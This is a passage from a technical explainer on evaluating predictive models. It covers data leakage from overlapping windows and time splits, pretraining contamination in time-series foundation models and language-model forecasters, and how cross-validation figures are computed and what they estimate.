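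When data are split by both date and patient, the training set can still overlap the test period. Fracarolli and Riezler first assigned each patient to a period by the date of the first record. Some patients came back years later, and their later records went into the training set, which then overlapped the test period by 13 months. They fixed this by dropping every patient whose records crossed a cut-off, which removed only 38 of 2,694 patients.

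### Overlapping windows

Many models for sensor data take a window of consecutive readings as input. Researchers often cut a long series into overlapping windows before splitting them into training and test sets. The example below uses eight daily temperatures: 20, 21, 23, 22, 24, 25, 27 and 26 degrees. In each window, the first three temperatures are the inputs and the fourth is the value to predict.

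| Window | Inputs | Answer | Shuffled split | Split by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 21, 23 | 22 | train | train |
| 2 | 21, 23, 22 | 24 | train | train |
| 3 | 23, 22, 24 | 25 | test | train |
| 4 | 22, 24, 25 | 27 | train | test |
| 5 | 24, 25, 27 | 26 | test | test |

Under the shuffled split, the training set contains every number in window 3, including its answer, 25, which is an input in window 4. The windows on either side of window 3 are also near-copies of it. Under the split by time, the training data also contains the inputs of window 4, but this overlap is harmless because a forecaster would know those inputs by then and the answer, 27, is not in the training data. If the answer instead describes the whole window, such as whether a machine was faulty during it, the evaluator should drop the windows that cross the cut-off.

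Shuffling long, overlapping windows before splitting them leaves almost no independent test cases. If each window has 30 readings and starts one reading later than the one before, neighbours share 29 readings. When a random 80% of the windows go into training, about 96% of test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set (1 − 0.2 × 0.2).

Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, measured the effect on vibration data from a bearing run until it failed. A neural network classified how worn the bearing was. The team kept the network and the raw data the same and changed the split.

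| Split | Accuracy | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cut overlapping windows, then shuffle them | 99.9% ± 0.2 | Near-copies in training and test |
| Shuffle the rows, then cut windows | 21.7% (one run) | Each window joins unrelated moments |
| Assign 16 long chunks at random, then cut windows | 13.0% ± 26.1 | Some classes missing from the test set |
| Assign 44 shorter chunks at random, then cut windows | 30.0% ± 15.5 | Very little training data, from one bearing |

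The 99.9% figure is clearly an artefact. The classes depend only on how far through its life the bearing is, so neighbouring windows nearly always share a class, and the network only has to match a window to its neighbour.

None of the other figures shows what the accuracy should have been. Shamim and colleagues accept the 30% figure as valid, but guessing could do better. In the three-class version of the data, the first class covers 55% of the bearing's life, so always choosing it would score roughly 55% if the test set had the same mix. The team also used the error on a second task, predicting remaining life, to decide when to stop training, and the network's classification accuracy fell sharply early in training. The gap of about 70 points between 99.9% and 30% therefore reflects scarce data and a training fault as well as leakage.

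The chunk split isn't chronological either, because the training set can include chunks recorded after a test chunk. A chronological cut-off wouldn't work on this dataset, because the most worn class occurs only at the end. A cut after 80% of the bearing's life would leave no examples of that class in the training set. A fair test would need several bearings that ran to failure, with some held out entirely.

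Albelali and Ahmed isolated the effect of the order more cleanly by cutting windows from 1,462 daily temperatures either before or after splitting the data. The table shows how much lower the RMSE looked when they cut the windows first.

| Horizon | Single cut-off | Ten unshuffled folds |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| Two days | −2.5% | 19.3% |
| Three days | 2.6% | 20.5% |

The worked example suggests that the single cut-off was barely affected because no training window comes after the test period, so none can contain a test answer. In cross-validation, most folds are immediately followed by training windows that contain test answers. The size of the effect is less certain, because the ten-fold RMSE without leakage for the two-day forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.47 across repeated runs, more than the 0.40 difference due to cutting the windows first.

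In the three-day forecasts, the choice of validation design affected the error more than the leak did. With windows cut after splitting, the RMSE was 2.89 in ten-fold cross-validation and 2.03 with a single cut-off. Albelali and Ahmed recommend splitting the data before cutting windows and leaving a buffer between folds that would otherwise overlap.

### How far random and chronological figures differ

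The next table adds two studies to the ship and intensive-care data. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026) predicted clicks on online advertisements. *Experimental Evaluation of Train and Test Split Strategies in Link Prediction* (de Bruin, Veenman and colleagues, 2021) predicted which pairs of people in a network would interact next. The second study used average precision, which is higher when a model ranks the true pairs near the top.

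| Data and model | Measure | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship fuel, XGBoost (boosted trees) | Within 15% of truth | over 99% | 59.1% |
| Ship fuel, ridge regression | Within 15% of truth | 74.4% | 82.4% |
| Clicks, first starting date, logistic regression | AUC | 0.7455 | 0.7320 |
| Clicks, second starting date, logistic regression | AUC | 0.7455 | 0.7457 |
| Ask Ubuntu replies, boosted trees | Average precision | 0.023 | 0.0046 |
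| Enron emails, boosted trees | Average precision | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Intensive care, neural network | Accuracy | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| Intensive care, copying yesterday's answers | Accuracy | 96.2% | 96.1% |

In the ship data, XGBoost and the other penalized linear models show the same reversal as the random forest and ridge regression. The tree models' training R² stayed above 0.98 under both splits. Under the random split, their test R² was almost as high, so comparing training and test scores, the usual check for overfitting, would not have revealed a problem.

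The reversal occurs partly because a random forest can't predict a fuel rate outside the range of its training data, while a linear model can extrapolate. The data also cover only August 2024 to June 2025, so the later test records come from a part of the year that the training data barely cover, if at all. Several years of data might narrow the gap between the model families. On a separate final test period, a formula with three fitted coefficients, based on the ship's speed and draft, had a lower RMSE than every tuned tree model given the same speed signal.

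In the click data, the difference in AUC between random and chronological splits depended heavily on the starting date. Liu trained three models on five days of traffic and tested them on the next day. The random split's AUC was 0.0135 to 0.0141 higher than this chronological split's. When Liu moved the training period and the test day forward by one day, the difference shrank to between −0.0009 and 0.0008.

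Training size may explain some of this gap, since the random split used 4.00 million training rows, compared with 3.34 million for the first starting date and 3.95 million for the second. It can't explain all of it, because a gap of 0.0087 to 0.0189 reappeared when Liu tested the second set of models two and three days later. The gap also depends on the metric. For logistic regression, calibration error (the mismatch between predicted and actual click rates) was only about half as large under the random split as under the chronological split at both starting dates, even though the AUC gap disappeared at the second.

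For links between people, scores were lower under the chronological split than under the random split on all six networks, with drops ranging from 25% on Enron to 80% on Ask Ubuntu. De Bruin and colleagues repeated the Ask Ubuntu comparison on ten separate periods and found a similar gap, with an average precision of 0.025 under the random split and 0.006 under the chronological split. Some of the gap could reflect a difference between the splits in the share of pairs that go on to interact, since average precision depends on that share.

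### Predicting later benchmark scores

Scores can drift even when the model stays the same, because the test questions change. Thomas and colleagues ran 19 versions of openly available language models on 12 datasets of dated items and grouped the scores by year or month. They predicted each model's score in the next period from its earlier scores. They did the same with published results from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that its organizers keep extending. The table shows the mean absolute error of these predictions, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

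| Predicted score | Dated datasets, yearly | Dated datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all past scores | 0.0308 | 0.0216 | 0.1549 |
| Last score | 0.0200 | 0.0174 | 0.0851 |
| Chronos-2, a forecasting model | 0.0194 | 0.0134 | 0.0884 |

The last score has a lower error than the all-time mean in every column, by 45% on LiveCodeBench. Older programming problems might have been in the models' training data, which would inflate early scores. When Thomas and colleagues kept only problems newer than each model's training data, the last score still had 39% lower error. A benchmark average over many years is therefore a poor estimate of how a model will do on next year's questions.

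Better predictions of the scores didn't always lead to a better choice of model. With yearly data, choosing by the last score found the best model more often than choosing by the all-time mean. With monthly data it found the best model less often, even though the last score predicted scores with lower error. A hard month lowers every model's score, and predicting that drop doesn't help to rank the models. After Thomas and colleagues removed the error common to all models, the last score's monthly advantage over the mean fell from 19.8% to 3.3%.

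Averaging over old scores can also preserve an outdated ranking. In sorting scientific papers into subjects, Llama-3.1-70B ranked first by all-time mean in all 11 years tested, although Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode was the best model in 10 of them.

### Weaknesses of chronological tests

A single cut-off tests a model on only one stretch of time, however many rows the test set has. Each of Liu's test sets had 2.6 to 5.3 million advertisements, all from a single day. Across the four days after the first training period, the random split's AUC ranged from 0.004 below the chronological figure to 0.016 above it. An evaluator who had tested on only one of those days could have reported either that random splits overstate AUC or that they understate it. Testing from several cut-offs, and reporting each result as well as the average, shows this variation.

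When an expanding window is tested from several origins, the early models have less training data than the later ones. In the table at the start of this section, the first window has six years of data and the last has nine. If the error falls over the four tests, the reason may be the extra data or easier test years. The average error also comes from models trained on less data than the team's final model will have.

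Chittamuru and colleagues tried to make their folds more comparable. They divided the record into ten parts and used five cumulative stretches, each running from the start of the record to the end of one of the last five parts. They then split each stretch into 80% training and 20% validation data. This fixes the ratio, but later models are still trained on more data, and neighbouring validation periods overlap a little.

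They also tried separate blocks, training on the first 90% of each of three stretches and validating on the rest. Ridge regression's R² averaged −12.2 with a standard deviation of 14.8, although this design often gave the lowest RMSE of the three designs they compared. This is probably because fuel use varies little within a short validation period, so even a small error exceeds the variation that R² compares it with. For short test periods, RMSE or MAE is safer to average than R².

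Changes in the population also affect the error measured with a chronological split. In the intensive-care data, the chronological training set ended in October 2019 and the test set began in December 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of records with gastrointestinal dysfunction rose from 26.5% to 53.8%, and the share with cerebral dysfunction rose from 42.3% to 69.2%. The hospital had also changed its questionnaire partway through the training period. Fracarolli and Riezler therefore base no claim on this comparison and treat it as a test of a large change in patients, not of elapsed time alone.

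The figure is still valid, since a hospital that had installed the model in December 2020 would have faced those patients, but it is a poor guide to the error in an ordinary year. Switching to a chronological split also affected some results much less than others. The neural network in the table lost 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, copying yesterday's answers lost 0.1, and the best model's lead over the simple rule in macro-F1 was 0.0020, almost the same as under the random split.

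A model may have a higher error on a later period because the model is outdated or because that period is harder to predict. One way to separate these causes is to train a second model on data from the test period, test both models on the same held-out cases, and subtract the second model's error from the first's. Thomas and colleagues did this with small language models, each trained on web text from a single year. The remaining error grew with the number of years between the training and test text, and it grew faster when the training text was older than the test text. Since the subtraction removed the difficulty of each test year, this is good evidence that the models become outdated.

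### When ordinary cross-validation works on a time series

Shuffled folds are valid for one important class of time-series models. An autoregressive model predicts a value from the values just before it, for example

y(t) = a·y(t − 1) + b·y(t − 2) + e(t),

where a and b are fitted numbers and e(t) is the error left over. Each row of the training table contains two past values and the value that followed. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, showed that ordinary k-fold cross-validation works for purely autoregressive models if their errors are uncorrelated. In that case, a neighbouring row's error tells the model nothing about the error in the test row, so having that neighbour in training gives no unfair help.

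The condition fails if the model leaves out something that matters. Suppose the series follows the equation above, but an analyst uses only y(t − 1). The error then contains part of the effect of y(t − 2), which carries over from one row to the next. Training and test rows therefore have related errors, and a shuffled test tends to make the model look more accurate than it is. Including too many past values is safer than including too few. *lassopack* (2019), which describes a software package for penalized regression, notes that an overfitted autoregressive model still has uncorrelated errors if nothing else is badly wrong with it. An analyst can check the condition by fitting the model and measuring the correlation between successive errors.

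Where the condition holds, cross-validation makes better use of a short series. With 60 monthly values, a cut-off at 80% leaves 12 months for testing, while five-fold cross-validation scores every month that has enough values before it.

This result doesn't justify the random splits described above. The ship models use no past fuel values, and the rainfall forest in *RainCheck* that was given only station and date uses no past rainfall, so neither is autoregressive. The bearing network takes a window of past readings, but it predicts a class that stays the same for hundreds of rows, so its errors on neighbouring windows are unlikely to be independent.

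*Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) gives a criterion for when standard cross-validation with squared error is suitable for correlated data more generally. When it isn't, the paper leaves the folds unchanged and adds a correction to the estimate, which removes the bias in many settings. The correction accounts for correlation in the available data, but only later data can reveal a change like the one in the intensive-care patients.

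## Testing pretrained models on data they may have seen

A split by time works when the evaluator controls what the model trains on. Evaluators don't have that control over time-series foundation models, which developers train once on large collections of series from public archives. Users then give the model recent values of a new series and get a forecast without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Most benchmarks come from the same archives. An evaluator can hide everything after January 2020, but if the developers trained on the whole series, the hidden values were already in the training data.

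Leakage is direct when the training corpus contained the test series itself, and indirect when it contained closely related series from the same period, such as readings from a nearby rain gauge that recorded the same storms. *Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traces the data behind 15 prominent models and reports that only 7% of the datasets had never been used for training or fine-tuning. Lag-Llama's training data included a set of Australian electricity demand series that served as a zero-shot test for Chronos, so those series can't provide a fair comparison of the two models. Comparing dataset names can miss such overlaps, because one set of electricity loads circulates as both "Electricity" and "ECL".

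### How much lower the error looks

Meyer and colleagues found direct leakage in *FoundTS*, a benchmark published by Li, Qiu and colleagues (2024). Three of its test datasets had been in the training data of the models TimesFM, UniTS and TTM. Meyer and colleagues report that on those datasets the exposed models had a mean squared error 47% to 184% lower than that of the best unexposed model. On the other datasets, the best foundation model led by only 0.3% to 14%.

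The paper doesn't define the percentages in its range of 47% to 184%, which can't be literal reductions because an error cannot fall by more than 100%. It probably divides the difference between the two models' errors by the exposed model's error. If the exposed model has an error of 1.00 and the unexposed one 2.84, the unexposed error is 184% higher, but the exposed error is only 65% lower. If so, the reported range means a reduction of 32% to 65%. This is still large, but it doesn't measure leakage alone, since the leaked and unleaked figures come from different datasets. Meyer and colleagues say that a proper comparison should use the same datasets.

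Retraining a model without the benchmark data gives better evidence. Aksu and colleagues trained the foundation model Moirai on a corpus that did not overlap with their benchmark, then compared it with an earlier Moirai whose corpus contained about 0.1% of the benchmark data. In the summary by Meyer and colleagues, the earlier model's mean absolute percentage error was lower by an average of 8 points at short horizons and 29 at long ones. The advantage was 4 points for the small version and 34 for the large one. These averages are approximate because the results table gives the same twelve values for two datasets, apparently a copying error. The two corpora may also have differed in other ways.

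Leakage can also be indirect, through training series related to the test series. Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast Madrid metro ridership with a model trained only on other transport series, such as buses and trains. The MAE was 248 when those series ran through the test period and 439 when they stopped before it. Nearly all the training series were closely related to the metro, so this is close to a worst case. Meyer and colleagues used a smaller share of related series. They trained a small network on 484 series, only seven of them stock indices, and forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. Extending the seven indices through that year's crash reduced the MAE up to 1 May from 217 to 190, and the error fell in eight of ten runs. After 1 May, the two versions had almost the same error.

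### Rain gauges inside and outside the Chronos corpus

In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) measured direct leakage in a released model without retraining it. The training files of Chronos include some gauges from a US rainfall archive but not others from the same network. The team gave the model the first 512 days of each 576-day window and scored its forecast of the last 64. They matched 299 of 300 windows day by day to the training files and dropped the remaining one, which had a missing day.

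Testing for leakage first required a metric that responded to differences between models. Two standard metrics barely did, because about 73% of days were dry, so they would have shown no leakage however much there was. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) uses the median forecast, which is zero whether a model gives rain a 20% or a 40% chance. Forecasting zero every day would have given a MASE of 0.6398, the same as the Chronos model with 46 million parameters. The weighted quantile loss, which scores nine points of the forecast distribution, changed only in the third decimal place between model sizes.

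Yang and colleagues therefore used cross-entropy, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the rain that fell. The table shows it for the 46-million-parameter model, in nats (natural-log units) summed over the forecast.

| Gauges | Period | In the corpus | Windows | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus gauges | 2010–2014 | Yes | 299 | 139.7 |
| Other gauges in the network | 2010–2014 | No | 300 | 134.7 |
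| Other gauges in the network | From June 2024 | No | 1,055 | 124.4 |

The model did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. The 95% interval for the difference between the first two rows ran from −5.65 to 16.05 nats, so the data were compatible with an advantage from training on a gauge of at most 5.65 nats, or 4.2% of 134.7. Rainfall at the training gauges was also harder to predict, which could hide an advantage. After the team adjusted for this, the bound was 4.8–5.2% across four sizes of Chronos, or 5.2–5.7% when they allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms.

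Five models from other families, whose published training lists don't include these gauges, also did worse on them. Using those models as the control, with no adjustment for difficulty, gave a similar bound of 5.8%. However, the study could not reliably detect an effect of 5%. A true advantage would have needed to be 11.5% to have an 80% chance of being detected, and the bound is below that only because the observed difference was in the opposite direction.

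To test when leakage can be detected, Yang and colleagues planted rainfall windows in a training corpus and continued training released models on it. The planted windows included near-copies, which had a correlation of 0.99 with the test window, and blends of the test window with another window. They counted a group of planted windows as detectable if the model improved clearly more on them than on 400 windows it was not trained on.

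| Model | Exact copies | Near-copies | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | None | None |
| Chronos, 709 million | 20 (8 in a finer test) | None | None |
| TimesFM, 200 million | 10 (9 in a finer test) | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM, 500 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | None | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai, small | None | None | None |

The numbers in the table are the fewest exposures at which the effect was detectable, and "none" means it was not detectable even at 320. The team estimates that the original Chronos training covered each day of a gauge's record about once in unmixed form and had about a 1 in 551 chance of including a given window whole, which is far below 8 exposures. The real thresholds are probably higher than those in the table, because the planted windows made up 19% of the corpus and came last in training.

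### Why both studies can be right

The bound of about 5% covers only what a gauge's own record added. The comparison gauges were also subject to indirect leakage, because their rainfall had a median correlation of 0.63 with that of nearby gauges in the corpus. Any benefit from those neighbours, or from general familiarity with American weather, applies to both groups and cancels out of the comparison. The Madrid experiment measured this kind of benefit. Retraining Moirai on a different corpus can also change what it learns from related series.

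Repetition and model size also matter. The published training schedules of Moirai and TimesFM imply several passes over their data, compared with about one pass over each day of the Chronos gauge data. The small Moirai showed no sign of having memorized planted copies, which fits its modest 4-point advantage in the retraining experiment. The large Moirai gained 34 points in that experiment, but Yang and colleagues couldn't train it stably and so have no result for it. Their 5% figure therefore can't be used to correct results for other models or datasets.

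### Why newer data does not isolate leakage

Meyer and colleagues recommend testing only on data recorded after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. This rules out both kinds of leakage and gives a fair comparison on that period. But the difference between a model's old and new scores doesn't show how much leakage inflated the old one.

On the rain gauges, for example, cross-entropy was 10.2 nats lower on windows from June 2024 onwards than on 2010–2014 windows from the same pool of non-corpus gauges. This was about twice the difference between corpus and non-corpus gauges. The newer rainfall was easier to forecast, and a statistic computed from the rainfall alone partly distinguished the two periods (AUC 0.607). An evaluator who compared the corpus windows with the newer ones would have found a lower loss on unseen data and missed any leakage. If the later years had been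 harder to forecast, the same comparison would have suggested leakage even if there was none.

*Fidel-TS* (2025) compared foundation models with models trained on each dataset and reports that the zero-shot advantage foundation models had on older benchmarks did not appear on its own data. The difference could come from leakage in the old benchmarks or from harder series in the new one. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), which uses live data, foundation models consistently beat classical statistical methods, so their advantage over simple baselines isn't entirely due to leakage.

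An evaluator can also test the model itself for signs of exposure. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) briefly trains a model on a dataset and checks whether it adapts unusually fast, which suggests that it was already trained on that data. Yang and colleagues tried one of its signals, the distance the model's weights move. The signal responded to heavily planted copies but did not separate the gauges in the corpus from the others.

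### Language models as forecasters of past events

Researchers often test language models as forecasters by backtesting, or asking them about past events as if they had not happened yet. The answers may be in the model's training text. Researchers usually check for this by comparing the model's scores on events before and after its knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training data supposedly end. A study cited in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found that the risk-adjusted returns of language-model trading agents fell by 51–62% after the cut-off.

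Worse performance on newer questions doesn't prove leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after their cut-offs. None could have memorized an answer, yet four did significantly better on the older questions, which the usual check would count as leakage. Training data is legitimately more useful for questions closer to the cut-off, because the information in it goes out of date.

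They also proved that one cannot separate the two causes using scores alone. Suppose a model's Brier score, the mean squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (coded 0 or 1), is 0.15 before the cut-off and 0.20 after. Without leakage, the earlier score might have been 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25, which would make the inflation 0, 0.05 or 0.10. Testing on more questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely but wouldn't show what the score would have been without leakage.

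Even a partial leak can distort the score a lot. If a model would give an event a 40% chance without leaked information and the event happens, its squared error is 0.36. A leaked hint that raises the forecast to 70%, halfway to certainty, reduces the error to 0.09. That is three quarters of the reduction that a forecast of 100% would achieve.

Zhang and Stadie recommend two ways to measure the inflation. One is to look for a sudden jump in error at the training cut-off, since error should rise only gradually as a model's knowledge goes out of date. The other is to subtract the change in error of a second model that cannot have seen any of the answers. The second model's knowledge must go out of date at the same rate, or the difference will be misleading.

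With a matched control, none of the five models tested showed significant leakage, though the test could have missed inflation below roughly 0.05 to 0.10. GPT-5.5 did show a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cut-off when compared with archived live forecasts from related models. That result is tentative because one side of the cut-off had only 60 questions, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a non-significant jump of 0.034.

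A model's stated cut-off date may be wrong. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, recommend using only events after the model's release, or leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cut-off. They add that later changes to the instructions a company gives its model can still reveal newer facts. Effective cut-offs can also be months earlier than the stated ones, as *FinCosmos* (2026) notes. A buffer is enough for a clean test, but the jump method needs a cut-off date that is correct to about a month.

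The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 asks a model whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the evaluator can already know the answer only if it is no. Paleka and colleagues found this fault in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another. They recommend keeping only questions that the evaluator could already have resolved, whatever the answer.

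### When the forecaster can search the web

Many forecasting systems search the web, and backtests usually restrict the search to pages dated before the question opened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on about 390 resolved questions.

| Share of questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
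|---|---|---|
| Major information from after the cut-off | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had been updated without a new date, and others showed recent headlines beside an old article. A language model judged the pages, and its judgments matched human ratings 76% of the time, so the shares are approximate.

On 93 questions, the Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The team chose questions for which the search had found the answer, so the average effect of leaks over all questions would be smaller.

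El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching copies of the web saved before the events being predicted. This keeps later information out of the pages, but it may still affect how they are ranked. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. They suggest ranking pages by simple word matching or with an older search model, though either may find worse evidence.

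Where frozen copies aren't available, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four safeguards: a date filter, a language model that removes leaky pages, data tools that return only earlier values, and a block on the sites used to settle the questions. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, instead check when each factual claim in the model's reasoning became public. They weight each claim by its influence on the forecast and report the weighted share that became public after the question date.

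On questions resolved after the models' cut-offs, date-filtered search raised this share from under 1% to 17–19%, and checking the claims reduced it to 3–4%. On older questions, the check cut the share by 83–89% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. But the check can only catch leaks that appear in the written reasoning. The cleanest test is still to collect forecasts before the events happen, which can take months or years.

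## Cross-validation and pooled out-of-fold predictions

Holding out a test set uses up data. A team that sets aside 20 of its 100 patients has only 80 left to fit the model on, and 20 is still a small number for measuring an error. Cross-validation produces a test prediction for all 100 by fitting several models, each without a different part of the data. The evaluator:

1. Shuffles the cases and deals them into k folds of about equal size. If patients or sites must be new, all of a patient's or site's records go into the same fold.
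2. Sets the first fold aside and fits a model on the other k − 1 folds, repeating every step that learns from the data, such as scaling the inputs.
3. Predicts the cases in the first fold and stores these out-of-fold predictions.
4. Does the same for each remaining fold, until every case has one prediction.
5. Turns the predictions into one figure, either by scoring them all together or by scoring each fold and averaging.
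6. Fits the final model on all the data.

People will use the model from step 6, but the procedure never tests it. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, report that students often ask which of the k models to keep. The answer is none, because they serve only to show how well the fitting method works on data of this kind.

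Repeated k-fold cross-validation reshuffles the data and runs steps 1 to 5 again, so R repetitions require R × k fits. Leave-one-out sets k to the number of cases, N, so each fold contains one case and shuffling does not change the folds.

Repeating cross-validation with different shuffles makes the reported figure depend less on any one shuffle. In the constructed example where 20 small test sets gave accuracies from 77.8% to 94.4%, Baygin and colleagues also ran stratified five-fold cross-validation 20 times on the same 120 cases. Accuracies from these runs ranged only from 85.8% to 90.8%, and their mean was almost the same as that of the small test sets. The range is narrower partly because each run tests all 120 cases instead of 18. Both sets of results still depend on which 120 cases the team happened to collect.

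### What the figure estimates

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) show in *Cross-validation* that cross-validation estimates the average error of the fitting procedure better than it estimates the error of the final model, meaning that model's average loss over an unlimited number of new cases. To measure the procedure's average error directly, a researcher would collect many datasets of the same size from the same population, fit a model to each, and average the models' errors.

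The two quantities differ because some datasets happen to produce better models than others. Bates and colleagues asked whether the cross-validation figure is lower when the dataset has produced a good model. For ordinary least-squares regression scored by squared error, they proved that it isn't. The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear and that the noise is normal with constant variance. It has three steps:

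- For given inputs, the final model's true error depends only on its fitted coefficients.
- The cross-validation figure depends only on the final model's residuals, the differences between the answers and the fitted values. Adding a linear function of the inputs to every answer shifts each fold's model by exactly that function, so the out-of-fold errors stay the same.
- In this setting, the coefficients and the residuals are statistically independent once the inputs are fixed.

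If two laboratories study the same inputs but the random noise in their answers differs, each could estimate its own model's error as accurately from the other's cross-validation figure as from its own.

The proof covers only least squares, though Bates and colleagues cite earlier observations that cross-validation estimates correlate only weakly with the final model's error. The distinction matters most when the number of inputs is a sizeable fraction of the number of cases. With few inputs and many cases, models fitted to different datasets have nearly the same error, so it matters little which quantity the figure estimates.

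A held-out figure has the same limitation if the team refits its model on all the data after the test. If the team deploys the exact model it tested, the figure describes that model, so a held-out test is more useful to a hospital about to install one particular model. A researcher comparing two learning methods usually wants the average over datasets instead.

### How the number of folds changes the figure

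With k folds, each tested model trains on (k − 1)/k of the data, which is half for two folds, 80% for five and 90% for ten. Most models improve with more data, so the cross-validated error tends to overstate the error of a final model trained on all the data. This bias is larger when the error is still falling quickly as training data is added.

Kang and Lee (2026) measured such a curve in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*. Each case in their data is a vision-language model (an AI model that answers questions about images) and its scores on a set of public benchmarks. They used ridge regression to predict an AI model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the others. The table shows the MAE on AI models outside the training set, averaged over 30 random splits, with benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

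| Benchmark to predict | 1 training case | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMT-Bench | 0.114 | 0.061 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| ScienceQA | 0.168 | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.062 |
| TextVQA | 0.211 | 0.139 | 0.123 | 0.111 | 0.102 | – |
| BLINK | 0.119 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Suppose a team has 16 cases and wants to predict ScienceQA scores. Its final predictor, trained on all 16, has an error of about 0.086. Two-fold cross-validation trains on 8 at a time, so its error estimate would be about 0.103, which is 20% too high. Interpolating between those two points on a logarithmic scale gives roughly 0.091 for five folds and 0.089 for ten.

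With 128 cases, the number of folds hardly matters. Two-fold cross-validation would give an error of about 0.065 for ScienceQA instead of 0.062, and for MMT-Bench the two errors are equal to three decimals. An evaluator doesn't know the learning curve for a new problem in advance, so there is no standard correction. Tsamardinos and colleagues expect the bias to be largest for small datasets and rare classes, where extra cases help most.

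*Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning* (2020) tested this explanation on artificial data. The cross-validated AUC was considerably lower than the AUC of the model trained on the whole sample and tested on new cases. When the researchers refitted the models on 90% of the sample, the AUC on new cases was much closer to the cross-validated AUC. Most of the gap therefore came from the smaller training sets used in cross-validation.

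Leave-one-out trains each model on all the cases but one, so training size alone would favour it, but the practical gain over ten-fold cross-validation can be very small. Baygin and colleagues simulated 100 datasets of 80 cases each, with two equally common classes, and estimated the accuracy of two models with both methods.

| Model | Leave-one-out, mean ± SD over datasets | Ten-fold, mean ± SD over datasets |
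|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 75.5% ± 5.5 | 75.3% ± 6.0 |
| Unpruned decision tree | 66.4% ± 8.8 | 66.0% ± 7.5 |

The linear model's true accuracy was 75.5%, so both methods were nearly unbiased for it. Leave-one-out estimates varied slightly less than ten-fold estimates for the linear model and more for the tree, whose structure can change when a single case is missing. Leave-one-out also needed 80 fits per dataset instead of 10.

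### Pooled and fold-averaged scores

Step 5 allows two ways to calculate the figure. A pooled score applies the metric once to all the out-of-fold predictions, while a fold-averaged score applies it within each fold and averages the results. For MAE, mean squared error and accuracy, the two scores are equal if the folds are the same size or if each fold is weighted by its number of cases, because these metrics are themselves averages over cases.

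Other metrics can differ even with equal folds. The accuracy and F1 rows in the table come from the tutorial by Baygin and colleagues, and the other rows are invented.

| Metric | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold-averaged | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, equal folds | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4.47 |
| R², equal folds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| AUC, equal folds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, folds of 10 and 90 cases | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 81.0% |
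| F1, folds of 10 and 90 cases | 66.7% | 80.0% | 73.3% | 79.6% |

Pooled RMSE averages the squared errors from all folds before taking the root. Two equal-sized folds with mean squared errors of 4 and 36 therefore give √((4 + 36) / 2) = 4.47. When folds are equal in size, the pooled RMSE is never below the fold-averaged one, and the gap grows as the folds differ more in difficulty.

Pooled R² can be much higher than the R² within each fold. Suppose the true values are 0 and 2 in the first fold and 10 and 12 in the second, and the model predicts 1 for both cases in the first fold and 11 for both in the second. Each prediction equals its fold's mean, so R² is 0 within each fold. Over all four cases, the squared errors sum to 4 and the squared distances from the overall mean of 6 sum to 104, so R² is 1 − 4/104 = 0.96. The pooled score also reflects how well the model predicts differences between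 folds, which can account for most of the score when each fold is a different hospital or region.

For the fold-averaged R², the evaluator also has to choose whether to estimate the variance in the denominator from the training folds or from the fold left out, as *The out-of-sample R²* (2023) describes. Leave-one-out cross-validation can't use the left-out fold, because a single case has no variance.

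Pooling out-of-fold predictions can lower the AUC even when each fold ranks its own cases correctly. Suppose the positive case scores 0.4 and the negative case 0.3 in the first fold, and the positive scores 0.8 and the negative 0.7 in the second. Each fold has an AUC of 1. Pooling adds two pairs that cross the folds, and one is in the wrong order because the positive at 0.4 scores below the negative at 0.7. The pooled AUC is therefore 3/4.

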